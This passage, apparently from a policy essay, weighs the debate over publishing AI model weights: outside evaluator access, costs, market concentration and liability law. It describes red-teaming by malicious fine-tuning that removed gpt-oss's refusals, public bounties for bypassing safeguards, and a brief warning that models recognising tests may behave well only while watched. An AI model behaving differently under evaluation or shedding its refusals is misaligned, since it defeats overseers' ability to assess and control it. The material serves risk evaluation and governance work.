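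For people who want to build products, Seger and colleagues suggest plugins, which connect a hosted model to other services. The developer or an outside auditor could review each plugin before publication. This preserves much of the public's inventiveness, but a developer that does the reviewing can reject plugins that compete with its own products.

In a safety bounty, members of the public can test a model through an API without being vetted, and they earn a reward for reporting a new way around its safeguards or an unexpected ability. OpenAI's early trial with ChatGPT drew over 1,500 submissions for a total of $20,000 in API credits. OpenAI learned which kinds of attack were most common, but the submissions seemed to include few problems its own testers had not already found.

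Testing through an API is an inexpensive way to have many people examine a model, and a developer can vet the best testers and offer them deeper access. But Seger and colleagues say it is unclear how much the API hampers outside testers. The trial doesn't settle the question, because the small number of discoveries could mean either that OpenAI's testers had been thorough or that outsiders could not look deeply enough.

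### Who chooses the outsiders

All these arrangements except bounties require somebody to decide who gets access, and Seger and colleagues warn that leaving this to developers is risky. A developer with too many applications may choose people it knows. It is also likely to prefer collaborators who support its market interests and auditors who are unlikely to embarrass it.

Under restricted access, academics can do good research without interference, but its direction still depends on what the developer lets them see. Seger and colleagues call this "independence by permissions." With the newest models, researchers may not know which permissions to ask for, and the developer has little reason to tell them everything it knows or suspects.

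Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests could decide who gets access and how much. They thought the Frontier AI Taskforce might take on this role in the UK. The earlier *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) includes a proposal for a neutral "staged release board" to choose who receives early access. Auditors could then report unflattering results without worrying that the developer would deny them access to the next model.

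Such an independent board would choose with less favouritism than the developer, but it could not reproduce the scrutiny that open release allows, because it would still have to know in advance who might find something useful. The reporter who traced the Lensa app's sexualised pictures to a public dataset did not have to apply to a committee or explain what she expected to discover.

### What outsiders received in 2025 and 2026

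Some evaluators have gained much more than query access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, assessed the risk that agents inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. The companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

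On Casper and colleagues' scale, this is grey-box access with some outside-the-box information. The companies could refuse to let METR disclose non-public evidence, including damaging facts, but METR reports that they had no editorial control, so they could not rewrite its conclusions. The companies took part voluntarily, and METR had to negotiate the process without an established template.

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that this progress might not be enough. It expects that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about whether people could lose control of advanced models. Apollo is not a neutral party, since it evaluates AI models itself and three of its staff co-wrote the Casper paper. Its warning is still consistent with that paper's argument, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only while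 evaluators are questioning it.

OpenAI gives a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. This access serves a different purpose from an audit because it lets selected defenders use a dangerous ability without necessarily helping anyone else learn how dangerous the model is.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could have the on-site access that Casper and colleagues recommend. The value of these commitments depends on their terms, particularly whether the evaluators can fine-tune the models, whether they can publish without approval, and who can dismiss them.

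Researchers who want a copy of the weights still depend mainly on developers who publish them. Epoch AI's data on leading models list GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as available through an API. The open-weight models in the same data, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, score lower.

### How much time one developer can buy

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points on an index that combines many tests of ability. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

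The average lag is only a rough guide to any one model. Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6, a little below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap between the two scores. The lag also varies by task. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and AISI found a lag of four to seven months for cyberattacks.

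Four months is short compared with the time staged release requires. GPT-2's staged release took nine months, and Solaiman notes that substantial research on a model's effects on society generally takes many weeks, often months and sometimes years. If a leading developer keeps its model behind an API for nine months while other companies keep publishing at their usual pace, a comparable open model will probably appear before half that time has passed. After that, withholding the weights prevents little except misuse of the developer's own model, while the public still goes without the benefits of having them.

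Selling access to a model through an API may help competitors catch up sooner. Seger and colleagues mention that people can greatly improve a smaller model by training it on the answers of a more capable one. Competitors can therefore train on the answers they buy from a developer's best model, unless the developer detects and blocks them.

A four-month delay still has some value, because a developer can use the time to warn software makers or finish an audit. But a longer delay requires other developers to wait too, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models. It would also affect research more. Researchers can manage without the weights of the newest closed model partly because somebody else will soon publish a model nearly as good. If every developer near the frontier withheld its weights, researchers would have to rely on older models and whatever access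 the developers chose to give them.

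## Whether open release spreads power

If researchers can study the best models only on terms that a few companies set, those companies have power over research as well as their own products. Every group in the dispute claims to oppose this kind of concentration. Eiras and colleagues and Zuckerberg go furthest, arguing that spreading powerful AI widely would help prevent a catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues claim more modestly that open models let more people decide how AI behaves and compete to build products with it. Seger and colleagues also want to distribute control over AI, but think publishing weights achieves only part of that.

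The industry critics Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that openness can strengthen the companies whose power its advocates hope to reduce.

### Four kinds of democratization

Seger and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to spread influence over AI, because the leading AI companies are unelected and mainly serve themselves and their shareholders. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI defended publishing Stable Diffusion by saying his company trusted the community more than a "centralized, unelected entity". Open-source software has also weakened the dominance of large companies before. The Linux kernel, for example, is the core of several operating systems that compete with Windows and macOS.

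Seger and colleagues doubt that open models will have the same effect. They divide the democratization of AI into four kinds and ask how much openness contributes to each:

- Development: more people help to design and build AI. Openness contributes most here, because anyone with the skills can examine a model, change it and learn from it. But few organisations can afford to work on the most capable models. The people in open-source communities also tend to resemble one another in wealth, culture, gender and location, so giving power to them is different from giving it to the public.
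- Use: more people benefit from AI applications. Developers can adapt an open model to needs that its maker ignored, though most people also need an interface that takes no technical knowledge.
- Profits: the wealth from AI reaches more people. A company that gives its model away collects less of the money that others make with it, and faces competitors who build on it. Seger and colleagues expect this pressure to be limited at the frontier. They suggest other measures, such as taxation, payment for people whose work went into the training data, and a "windfall clause", in which a company promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.
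- Governance: more people have a say in which systems companies build, who may use them and under what rules. Openness contributes least here, since it gives some influence to people who develop AI and very little to everyone else.

This ranking is based on reasoning, without measurements of any of the four effects. The reasoning is most convincing for governance. A company that publishes a model's weights decides for everyone the model might affect, usually without consulting any of them. A company that withholds the weights also decides alone.

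The ranking is easier to dispute for use. Seger and colleagues point out that people can benefit from a system without operating it. If a system that designs medicines could also design poisons, a designated user could run it in a controlled setting and make the medicines available to everyone. But that user would choose which diseases to work on, and patients with a rare disease might wait a long time. Restricted use can spread benefits fairly only if somebody governs the user well, so the second kind of democratization partly depends on the fourth.

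### Giving the public a say

Seger and colleagues want to democratize governance directly, for example through public deliberation. A developer or a government could collect opinions cheaply through an online platform such as Pol.is, or convene a citizens' assembly chosen by lot to resemble the affected population. By 2023, Meta had already run national and international pilots of such deliberation and then a nearly global one, and OpenAI was funding experiments in setting rules for AI systems democratically.

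Another method is to change who controls the companies. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, has clearer legal standing to put the public's interests ahead of its shareholders', but it need not involve the public. Seger and colleagues also describe a stronger arrangement that uses a "golden share", a nominal share that can outvote all the others. A trust could hold it, run by a committee elected by stakeholders or chosen by lottery from the public. Or a company could have a democratically selected oversight board that votes on certain decisions.

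The golden share would transfer real power, which may be why it is the hardest option to imagine a company adopting voluntarily. Deliberation is easier to arrange, but the result is binding only if the company agrees beforehand to follow it. The company can also choose a minor question, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics, and so give the assembly no influence over whether it publishes the weights.

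Meta's promise in 2026 to let its independent directors approve safety criteria for releases is a small step toward democratic oversight, but the public does not choose company directors.

Seger and colleagues would also let the public deliberate about access to models, which could conflict with their safety advice. An assembly might vote to publish a model that the risk assessors consider dangerous, and people in other countries would bear some of the risk without having had a vote. Government regulation, which they also recommend, could limit what an assembly could decide, but it would not give people in other countries a vote.

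### Deciding how a model behaves

Seger's low ranking for governance seems to contradict Kapoor and colleagues, who think openness distributes power over what counts as acceptable behaviour in a model, but the two groups are mostly describing different decisions. A broadcaster in a small country could download a model and train it to discuss local politics in a way its audience thinks fair. The broadcaster would then no longer depend on a foreign company's idea of fairness, which is the benefit Kapoor's group has in mind. But it would still have no influence over what the developer builds next or what other people do with their copies.

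Kapoor and colleagues make a similarly limited claim about competition. A company that controls one of a few closed models could use it to dominate the markets for products built on those models, but this is harder if other firms can download a good model. Kapoor and colleagues, citing Widder and colleagues, do not expect openness to make the markets for computing power and specialised chips more competitive, so these defenders of openness had already accepted an important part of the critics' case.

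### What it cost to train Llama 2

Both sides estimated the cost of training Llama 2 from the number of GPU-hours Meta reported. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, in this case an Nvidia A100. The last row of the table applies Kapoor's price to Seger's model.

| Estimate | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, Seger and colleagues | 1,720,320 | $1 to $2 | $1.7 million to $3.4 million |
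| Whole series, Kapoor and colleagues | 3.3 million | $1.80 | $5.9 million |
| Largest model at Kapoor's price | 1,720,320 | $1.80 | $3.1 million |

The two estimates are consistent. Kapoor's is higher mainly because it includes the smaller models, while the other covers only the largest, which took about 52% of the computing. Both leave out the cost of staff and data preparation, so a newcomer would have to spend more than either figure.

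Seger and colleagues use their estimate to show that misuse is cheap compared with training. Their figure of $4 an hour for running the model is the rent for two A100s, which are enough to hold its 129 gigabytes. At the same price per GPU-hour, the money needed to train the model would pay to run it on those two GPUs for 98 years.

Kapoor and colleagues show how expensive it is to develop a foundation model. Open release lets a start-up skip that expense and begin with a product. This makes it easier to compete with the developer's applications, but a start-up that builds on Llama 2 is hardly closer to being able to train a successor. Seger and colleagues cite a projection that training a frontier model would come to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, which would put competing at that level out of reach for nearly everyone.

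An open release saves an attacker and a start-up the same training cost, but that is nearly all of the attacker's computing bill and only part of the start-up's. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.2 to 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. An attacker who needs a thousand answers would pay $2 to $60. A start-up with a million users who each send ten prompts a day would pay $20,000 to $600,000 a day, and its total spending on prompts would pass the $3.1 million training cost in five days to five months.

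The cost of running models weakens the argument that open release increases competition, and Widder and colleagues emphasize this. They cite an informal estimate that running ChatGPT used more computing every week than training GPT-4 had. They also mention Alpaca, a Stanford model known for running on a laptop. Stanford's researchers took down its public chatbot because it cost too much to run and made things up.

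### How openness can serve large companies

Widder and colleagues do not oppose openness. They grant that the most open systems let outsiders inspect a model, reuse it and build on it. They call openness of this kind necessary for a level playing field but not sufficient, because building and running a large model takes resources that remain in few hands:

- Computing power. Most developers train models with CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, which works only on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI published an open alternative called Triton, but in 2023 that also worked only on Nvidia's chips.
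- Development frameworks, the toolkits that programmers use to build models. The two main ones are open source, but Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow. Three of PyTorch's four lead contributors worked for Meta and the other used to. Google designed TensorFlow to run well on its own chips, which it rents to customers.
- Data. Anyone can download large collections of text, but somebody must still select and clean it. The BLOOM project combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand.
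- Labour. People rate a model's answers and label toxic material so that it learns what to avoid. OpenAI used an outsourcing firm that paid workers in Kenya low wages to read horrific texts, and these workers later unionised.

Open data can even take power away from the people who supplied it. Widder and colleagues quote Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that feared being "colonised digitally" if it simply published its language data, because many indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology. The organisation wrote a licence that keeps the data under the guardianship of the people it came from.

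Widder and colleagues then argue from history that large companies know how to profit from openness. They give four examples:

1. IBM invested $1 billion in Linux in 1999, largely to weaken Microsoft.
2. Google published the Android operating system in 2007 and attracted developers, whose apps then attracted customers. The UK's competition authority found in 2022 that Google and Apple effectively shared the mobile market between them. It thought Android's openness had helped competition among apps but had not made it easier to launch a rival operating system.
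3. Amazon made its own version of MongoDB, a popular open-source database, and sold it as a cloud service in 2019. MongoDB's chief executive had complained that cloud companies took all the value and gave nothing back.
4. Meta published PyTorch, and Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that its popularity made it easier to fit outside developers' work into Meta's products.

They see the LLaMA leak in the same way. A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta was the one clear winner, because it had acquired "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Most outsiders were improving models built on Meta's architecture, so Meta could put their improvements straight into its products. Seger and colleagues draw on the same paper, expect the same long-term effect, and add that a company can hire from a community that already knows its tools.

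Widder and colleagues noticed that many of the loudest demands to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the large companies it supposedly threatens, and they say this is why they wrote their paper. They fear that if governments grant the exemptions without limiting these companies' power, openness could concentrate power further. *Nature* later accepted the paper.

### Compared with closed models

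Large companies gain from openness, but others may gain too, and the companies might be just as powerful if they kept their models closed. The same few firms would still own the chips and data centres, and they would also control the weights. A start-up that depends on a closed model can lose access or face a sudden price rise. If it has the weights, it can keep using the model and move it to another host. Openness can therefore make businesses less dependent on the developers of the models they use, even if the market for computing stays as concentrated as before.

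The historical examples are also mixed. IBM had selfish reasons for supporting Linux, but the result was more competition for Microsoft. Amazon's use of MongoDB shows a large company profiting from an open project at the expense of the company that published it, so the publisher isn't always the winner. (The rule that companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use Llama 2 would help prevent something similar from happening to Meta.)

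Android is the best example for Widder's side because its publisher kept control. Whether AI models turn out more like Linux or Android probably depends on how easily people can switch. Developers can often replace one language model with another, though they must repeat their fine-tuning and testing, whereas changing a phone's operating system means replacing the apps too.

This reply is weaker against the rest of the argument. Being free to choose a host matters less if there are few hosts and they all buy the same chips. The reply also doesn't justify exempting large companies from regulation, since a government can welcome open models and still regulate the firms that publish them.

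Some advocates of openness agree. Open Future had co-signed the 2023 paper asking for lighter duties on open-source developers. Its *AI and the Commons* (2024) accepted that openness alone is not a "magic bullet" and called for investment in public digital infrastructure. BLOOM is an encouraging precedent because its developers trained it on a French public supercomputer. But according to Widder and colleagues, Hewlett Packard Enterprise built that computer, and the finished model ran on Amazon's cloud service.

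### What had happened by 2026

Meta lost its lead in open-weight models, although the free-labour argument had seemed to imply that Meta would stay ahead. By 2026 Chinese start-ups led, and Meta sold access to its best models instead of publishing them. Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4-Pro and the GLM models were among the strongest open-weight models that year. American companies still published open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025 and Meta's small Muse Glimmer in 2026.

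This counts against the idea that publishing a model reliably secures the publisher's position, but less so against Widder and colleagues' wider argument. Meta may still have gained more from outsiders' work than it would have by keeping its models closed, and a change of leading publisher doesn't reduce the power of the companies that sell chips and computing.

It is also an ambiguous result for democratization. More companies in more countries can now build strong models, and people outside China can use the Chinese ones without permission. But the public has no more say over what a Chinese start-up builds than over what Meta builds. The start-ups could also stop publishing their models, as Meta largely did, leaving users with ageing copies.

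Evidence about who adopts open models consists mostly of individual cases. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself and could decide for itself what the model should do, which is a good example of what Kapoor and colleagues meant by spreading decisions about acceptable behaviour. Open release can also help attackers, such as the hackers who relied on DeepSeek in autumn 2026, if they were running a downloaded copy.

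Prices provide some evidence. In AISI's cyber tests, a long run with Claude Opus cost about 1.8 times as much as one with GLM-5.2 and 71 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse. Openness probably explains part of the difference, because any host can offer an open model and competition should push its price towards the cost of running it. But developers may also have designed these models to run cheaply, or be selling them at a loss to win customers. Isolating the effect of openness would require knowing how much closed developers cut their prices when a comparable open model appears.

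Market shares alone are not enough to determine whether open release spreads power. In a hypothetical market, customers buy 120 units of use from a closed developer at $10 each. Hosts then offer a slightly weaker open model at $2 a unit, and the closed developer halves its price to keep most of its customers.

| | Before the open model | After the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | 120 units at $10 | 100 units at $5 |
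| Hosts of the open model | None | 20 units at $2 |
| Customers' total spending | $1,200 | $540 |
| Closed developer's share of spending | 100% | 93% |

Customers spend less than half as much as before, but the closed developer still has 93% of the market by revenue. A regulator who looked only at market shares would miss the savings and conclude that the open model had hardly mattered. In Seger and colleagues' terms, the open model has democratized profits a great deal but barely changed who controls the leading model. The figures would not include copies that people run on their own computers.

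Broader complaints about concentration have continued. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* accuses large technology companies of shaping the AI market to consolidate their power, partly by locking customers into their products. West, one of the three critics of openness, works at the institute. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* similarly argues that the companies that dominated online platforms are now at the centre of AI. If both papers are right, open models have not ended this dominance, but that doesn't show how concentrated the market would be without them.

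Kapoor and colleagues asked competition regulators to measure the economic benefits of openness, but warned that these benefits might not appear if customers choose models mainly for quality. The individual cases and test prices from 2026 cannot replace such measurements. Regulators would need cloud providers' records of how much customers use each model, and closed developers' prices before and after each major open release.

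## Where the recommendations agree, and the remaining dispute over law

The main papers on each side cover different models and call for different kinds of evidence, so their headline claims conflict more than their full texts do. The table compares them, using the longer of the two Eiras papers.

| | Seger and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues | Eiras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk considered | Extreme harm from misuse, and flaws that spread into products | Deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology allow | Unsafe content and no recall; in the long term, uncontrolled AI or concentrated power |
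| Benefit claimed | Outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control, partly available in other ways | Shared decisions, innovation, research, transparency and competition | Much the same, plus lower cost, wider access and a balance of power |
| What counts as evidence | Signs of dangerous abilities, trends, and reasoning about attack and defence | A comparison with a baseline that includes existing defences | A comparison with closed models, existing safeguards and the attacker's resources |
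| Time horizon | Models likely to appear soon after 2023 | Models available in early 2024, with a method for later ones | Present models through to AGI |
| Recommendation | Assess first, and withhold some models at least initially | Measure marginal risk before imposing heavy burdens | Publish responsibly, and regulate misuse instead of development |

### What all of them accept

Both sides agree that publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed. Seger and colleagues write that it has no "undo" function, Kapoor and colleagues call it irreversible, and Eiras and colleagues count this irreversibility as a drawback. Both sides also recognize that risks can arise before the full weights are published. Seger and colleagues cite methods for reconstructing a partly published model and sharing it in full. Bommasani and colleagues, who defend openness, warn that hostile groups could use published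 data and code to retrain a model and do comparable harm. A rule covering only weights would therefore leave a gap, though only groups that can afford the training could exploit it.

Seger's group and Kapoor's group agree that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it openly, but they draw opposite lessons from this. Seger's group concludes that developers should be slower to publish. Kapoor's group points out that developers also cannot police what people do with a released model, so a law that makes them responsible for doing so requires something impossible. Both inferences are sound, and together they imply that the law can influence a developer mainly before publication.

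The papers also agree that "open or closed" is too crude a choice. Seger and colleagues call it a false dichotomy. Bommasani and colleagues redraw Solaiman's gradient with seven levels. These separate APIs that allow fine-tuning from those that don't, and divide models with public weights into three degrees of openness. Kapoor and colleagues use the two-way split for convenience but note that it hides which parts a developer releases, to whom, for what purposes, and how access changes over time.

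Because of this agreement, neither group could easily object to the other's proposal. Bommasani's group warns against laws that depend only on whether a model's weights are public, and Seger's group wants separate standards for each combination of components.

Kapoor and colleagues are the best-known sceptics about the evidence, but the others are nearly as frank about its limits. Eiras and colleagues warn that tests of a model may not resemble its real use, that its training data may have contained the test questions, and that researchers see little of how industry uses AI. Seger and colleagues describe their recommendations as incomplete and preliminary, and say it is hard to know when a model has crossed a dangerous line. Admitting these limits does least to weaken the position of Kapoor's group, because a call for research doesn't require weighing the risks against the benefits. The other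 two groups reach a verdict on evidence they call partial or tentative.

They all favour assessing risk too, but in different ways. Seger and colleagues want developers to do it before release, combining fixed safety tests with estimates of probability, as the nuclear industry does. The assessment would also cover the institutions and other tools the model will interact with. Kapoor and colleagues address their framework mainly to researchers. They ask developers to state publicly which safety practices they carry out and which they leave to people who build on the model, so that none are overlooked. Eiras and colleagues urge developers and hosting sites to adopt rigorous release policies.

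Only Seger's group says what a developer should do by default if a risk assessment has a bad result, which is to release the model in some way other than openly. Everyone can therefore agree to assess the risk first while disagreeing about what a developer must do if the result is bad.

Finally, none of them thinks that publishing weights is enough to make AI transparent or democratic. Kapoor and colleagues write that published weights allow some kinds of scrutiny but don't ensure that anyone carries them out. Seger and colleagues warn against equating open release with democratization. Eiras and colleagues call even open models "undemocratic" at present, because the companies that train them make the key decisions. They add that disclosure may not raise public trust unless non-experts can understand it. All three papers cite Widder's critique of openness.

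Bommasani and colleagues explain one reason why developers often publish weights without the training data. Artists sued Stability AI over a public dataset that allegedly included their work. A developer that hides its sources is less likely to face such a lawsuit than one that discloses them, even if both used the same material. Of the ten major developers the researchers had scored for transparency, only two released their data. Although the researchers worry more than the other groups about burdens on open developers, they conclude that a legal duty to disclose training data may help in some cases.

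### Whether openness had done more good than harm

Seger and colleagues argue for withholding some models, but they also make the firmest statement about past benefits, writing that open-sourcing has brought "substantial net benefits for most software and AI development processes". This claim combines decades of open-source software with a few years of open models. In their recommendations they are slightly more cautious, writing that past benefits "seem to have" clearly outweighed the risks.

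Kapoor and colleagues never make that claim. They find significant benefits, with caveats, a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, and a considerable marginal risk from intimate images made without consent. They don't combine these findings into an overall judgment, and their framework provides no way to do so.

Bommasani and colleagues also give no total. They think policy should support open models, and their largest figure for the benefits of openness comes from software. They cite a European Commission report that about €1 billion invested in open-source software had added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the European economy. The software figure is weak evidence about models, because some users have reason to skip a model's safety updates.

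Eiras and colleagues conclude that, overall, the benefits of open-source generative AI outweigh its risks. Their judgement concerns present and future policy, so it goes further than Seger's claim about the past. Like Seger, they start from the record of open-source software, and they argue that generative AI could repeat its success if developers follow well-defined principles.

None of these groups claims that open models had done more harm than good by 2024, and nobody had measured the net effect of open models alone. A legislator could fairly cite all of them against a general ban on open release, but saying they all agree that open models had proved beneficial would overstate what Kapoor's group wrote.

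### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI put much of the agreed advice into practice in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. They assumed that attackers would remove its refusals, so they tested what would remain. They called the method malicious fine-tuning, and it had three parts:

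1. They trained the model to stop refusing, by rewarding it for complying with dangerous requests.
2. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas, and with existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek's.

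The altered model did worse than o3 in both biology and cybersecurity. At most, it slightly raised the biological ability available from open-weight models. In cybersecurity, it failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time and tools badly. OpenAI reported that these results contributed to its decision to publish.

The experiment meets Seger's demand that testers fine-tune a model before release, and it uses the two baselines from Kapoor's definition of marginal risk. It covers only part of Kapoor's six-step framework, since it doesn't examine who the attackers are or how well society could defend itself.

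The comparison with o3 can be criticized because it relies on OpenAI's own rating of o3. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology because it could not rule out that level. If OpenAI was unsure where the "High" threshold lay, a model that scored slightly below o3 was not necessarily safely below that threshold.

"Worst-case" also has to mean the worst that OpenAI's staff could achieve in 2025. The test was demanding because they had more skill and computing power than almost any attacker. But attackers can keep the weights for years and use methods invented after the tests.

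OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to comment on its method, and published their recommendations, including those it rejected. This is better than no review, but OpenAI still designed, ran and judged the experiment itself. The company could follow nearly all of the shared advice and still decide alone what result would have stopped the release, so the agreements leave open who should make that decision.

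### Different horizons and different burdens of proof

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which models each paper means. Seger and colleagues don't claim that the models of 2023 were too risky to publish. Eiras and colleagues say catastrophic risks are not a substantial concern for existing models, because those models have such limited capabilities. The paper for withholding models and the paper for publishing them therefore give the same advice about a model like Llama 2.

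The different horizons also explain why evidence that satisfies one group doesn't persuade the other. A finding that Llama 2 adds little to a search engine is a good argument against restricting Llama 2, but it hardly bears on Seger's forecast about its successors. Likewise, a frightening result from a 2026 model wouldn't show that Kapoor's group had misjudged the models of early 2024, since they wrote that marginal risk would change as models and defences did.

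Other disagreements remain even over the same model, because Kapoor's group puts the burden of proof on whoever wants costly rules, while Seger's group puts it on the developer.

Suppose developers want to publish 100 highly capable models, 10 of them dangerous, and tests correctly identify half of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones but are inconclusive for the rest. Publishing every model not shown to be dangerous would release five dangerous ones, while withholding every model not shown to be safe would hold back 45 harmless ones.

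| Share of models that tests settle | Dangerous models published, if critics must prove danger | Harmless models withheld, if developers must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 45 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 |

With these numbers, the stricter rule is better if one dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as one harmless release does good. Better tests reduce both kinds of error in proportion, so they leave that ratio unchanged, but in this case they cut the total loss from choosing the wrong rule by four-fifths. The kind of research Kapoor's group wants would therefore make the dispute less important without settling who should bear the burden.

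The ratio falls if withholding is temporary. If a harmless model loses only a fifth of its benefit while developers finish testing it, the stricter rule is better once a dangerous release does 1.8 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Seger's words "at least initially" therefore matter a great deal. If regulators never lift the restriction, as some critics expect, the ratio returns to nine.

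Eiras and colleagues would openly release even AGI, partly because they fear concentrated power, while Seger's group worries more about misuse. This disagreement would remain even if both groups accepted the same time horizon and burden of proof.

### Who should answer for misuse

Seger and colleagues doubt that developers will assess risks properly unless the law requires it. Governments could require developers to test highly capable models before deployment, report dangerous abilities and give official auditors access. They could also specify when a developer may publish weights, and enforce the rules through licences beforehand or fines afterwards. Seger and colleagues also warn that regulation raises costs, that industry may capture the regulator, and that companies may use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

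Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, go into more detail about enforcement. They propose that expert bodies set safety standards, that developers register and report to the government, and that regulators have powers to enforce the standards, possibly including licensing for the most capable models. They also suggest it may be prudent not to open-source models with dangerous abilities until developers can deploy them safely. Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers, so the two papers' support for licensing is not independent.

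Liability is the alternative to rules that apply before release. Seger and colleagues would consider holding developers responsible for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen or avoided with due care. US law already does this in part, through negligence, product liability and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Seger and colleagues think liability is more flexible and less onerous than regulation, but hard to enforce when a criminal, rather than the developer, directly harms the victim.

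One of the cases they cite shows how hard it can be to hold a maker liable for a stranger's misuse of its product. In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (1999), a federal court in New York held that gun makers had a duty to take reasonable steps to keep their products from likely criminals. But New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that the makers owed the victims no such duty, and the verdict was overturned. A developer could make a similar defence if a stranger misused its model.

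Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. In the earlier example of a 3% chance of a $20 billion disaster, the expected harm is $600 million. A developer that can pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt expects to lose only $30 million, so liability gives it a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance, which Gopal and colleagues recommended, would narrow that gap because the insurer would charge for the risk of damages the developer could not pay itself.

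Bommasani and colleagues object that laws of this kind would fall hardest on open developers even if they treat all developers alike. They give three main reasons:

- Open developers control less of what happens after release, so liability for other people's use exposes them to more lawsuits. Some closed developers can afford to protect their customers against copyright claims, because they control how customers use the model.
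- Some governments want AI output to carry a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies it. Existing watermarks for text don't survive changes to the model, so an open developer can't guarantee them.
- Open developers are more likely to be short of money than the largest AI companies, which mostly keep their models closed.

The brief lists licensing among the policies likely to do disproportionate damage, but argues the point less fully. Its specific objection is that a threshold based on computing would miss image generators. This weakens the case for licensing as a remedy for fake intimate images, but does little to weaken the case for licensing as a precaution against biological weapons, because the models of concern there probably do take a lot of computing to train.

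An unequal burden isn't necessarily unfair. If open release does remove a developer's power to stop misuse, a law that makes developers pay for misuse should cost open developers more. It is hard to hold them liable for foreseeable risks without making every volunteer liable for every crime committed with a model. Seger's "due care" standard tries to do that. Bommasani's group might reply that a small developer would stop publishing long before a court defined due care.

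Eiras and colleagues want a clearer rule that regulates the improper use of models but leaves development unrestricted. Developers would not be liable for other people's illegal use unless they built the model to encourage it. For example, a university that published a language model would not be liable if someone else used it for fraud, but a developer who trained a model for fraud would be.

The hard case lies between those two. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model could help people attack hospitals, and the developer publishes the weights anyway for good commercial reasons. The Eiras rule would protect the developer because it didn't encourage misuse. Under Seger's approach, it might be liable because it foresaw the harm. The remaining legal dispute is probably over whether developers should be liable for harm they foresaw but didn't encourage.

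Regulating use has another weakness. When discussing closed developers, Eiras and colleagues argue that malicious people ignore rules, and this applies to rules about use too. Such rules can deter a company that wants to avoid a fine, and they let the police prosecute a fraudster afterwards, but they do little to prevent a single catastrophic attack by someone who doesn't expect to face a court.

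### What legislators chose

In December 2023 Bommasani and colleagues reported that the EU's newly negotiated AI Act appeared to exempt open models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing. The final Act treats open models differently depending on whether they pose "systemic risk". It presumes that models above that threshold do, and the European Commission can also designate models below it as posing such a risk.

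Below the systemic-risk threshold, the EU AI Act's rules are close to what the defenders of openness wanted. Providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and customers. They must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, a kind of disclosure that Bommasani's group thought might be useful. A licence that excludes very large companies, as Llama 2's does, wouldn't qualify for the exemption under the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

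Above the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, the Act is closer to the position of Seger's group. Open models are no longer exempt, and providers must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. By Meta's figures, its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took well over 10²⁵ operations to train, so these duties would apply to a model of that size whether or not its weights were public.

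The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get a government licence before releasing a model, and it doesn't make them generally liable for other people's crimes. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it in 2025.

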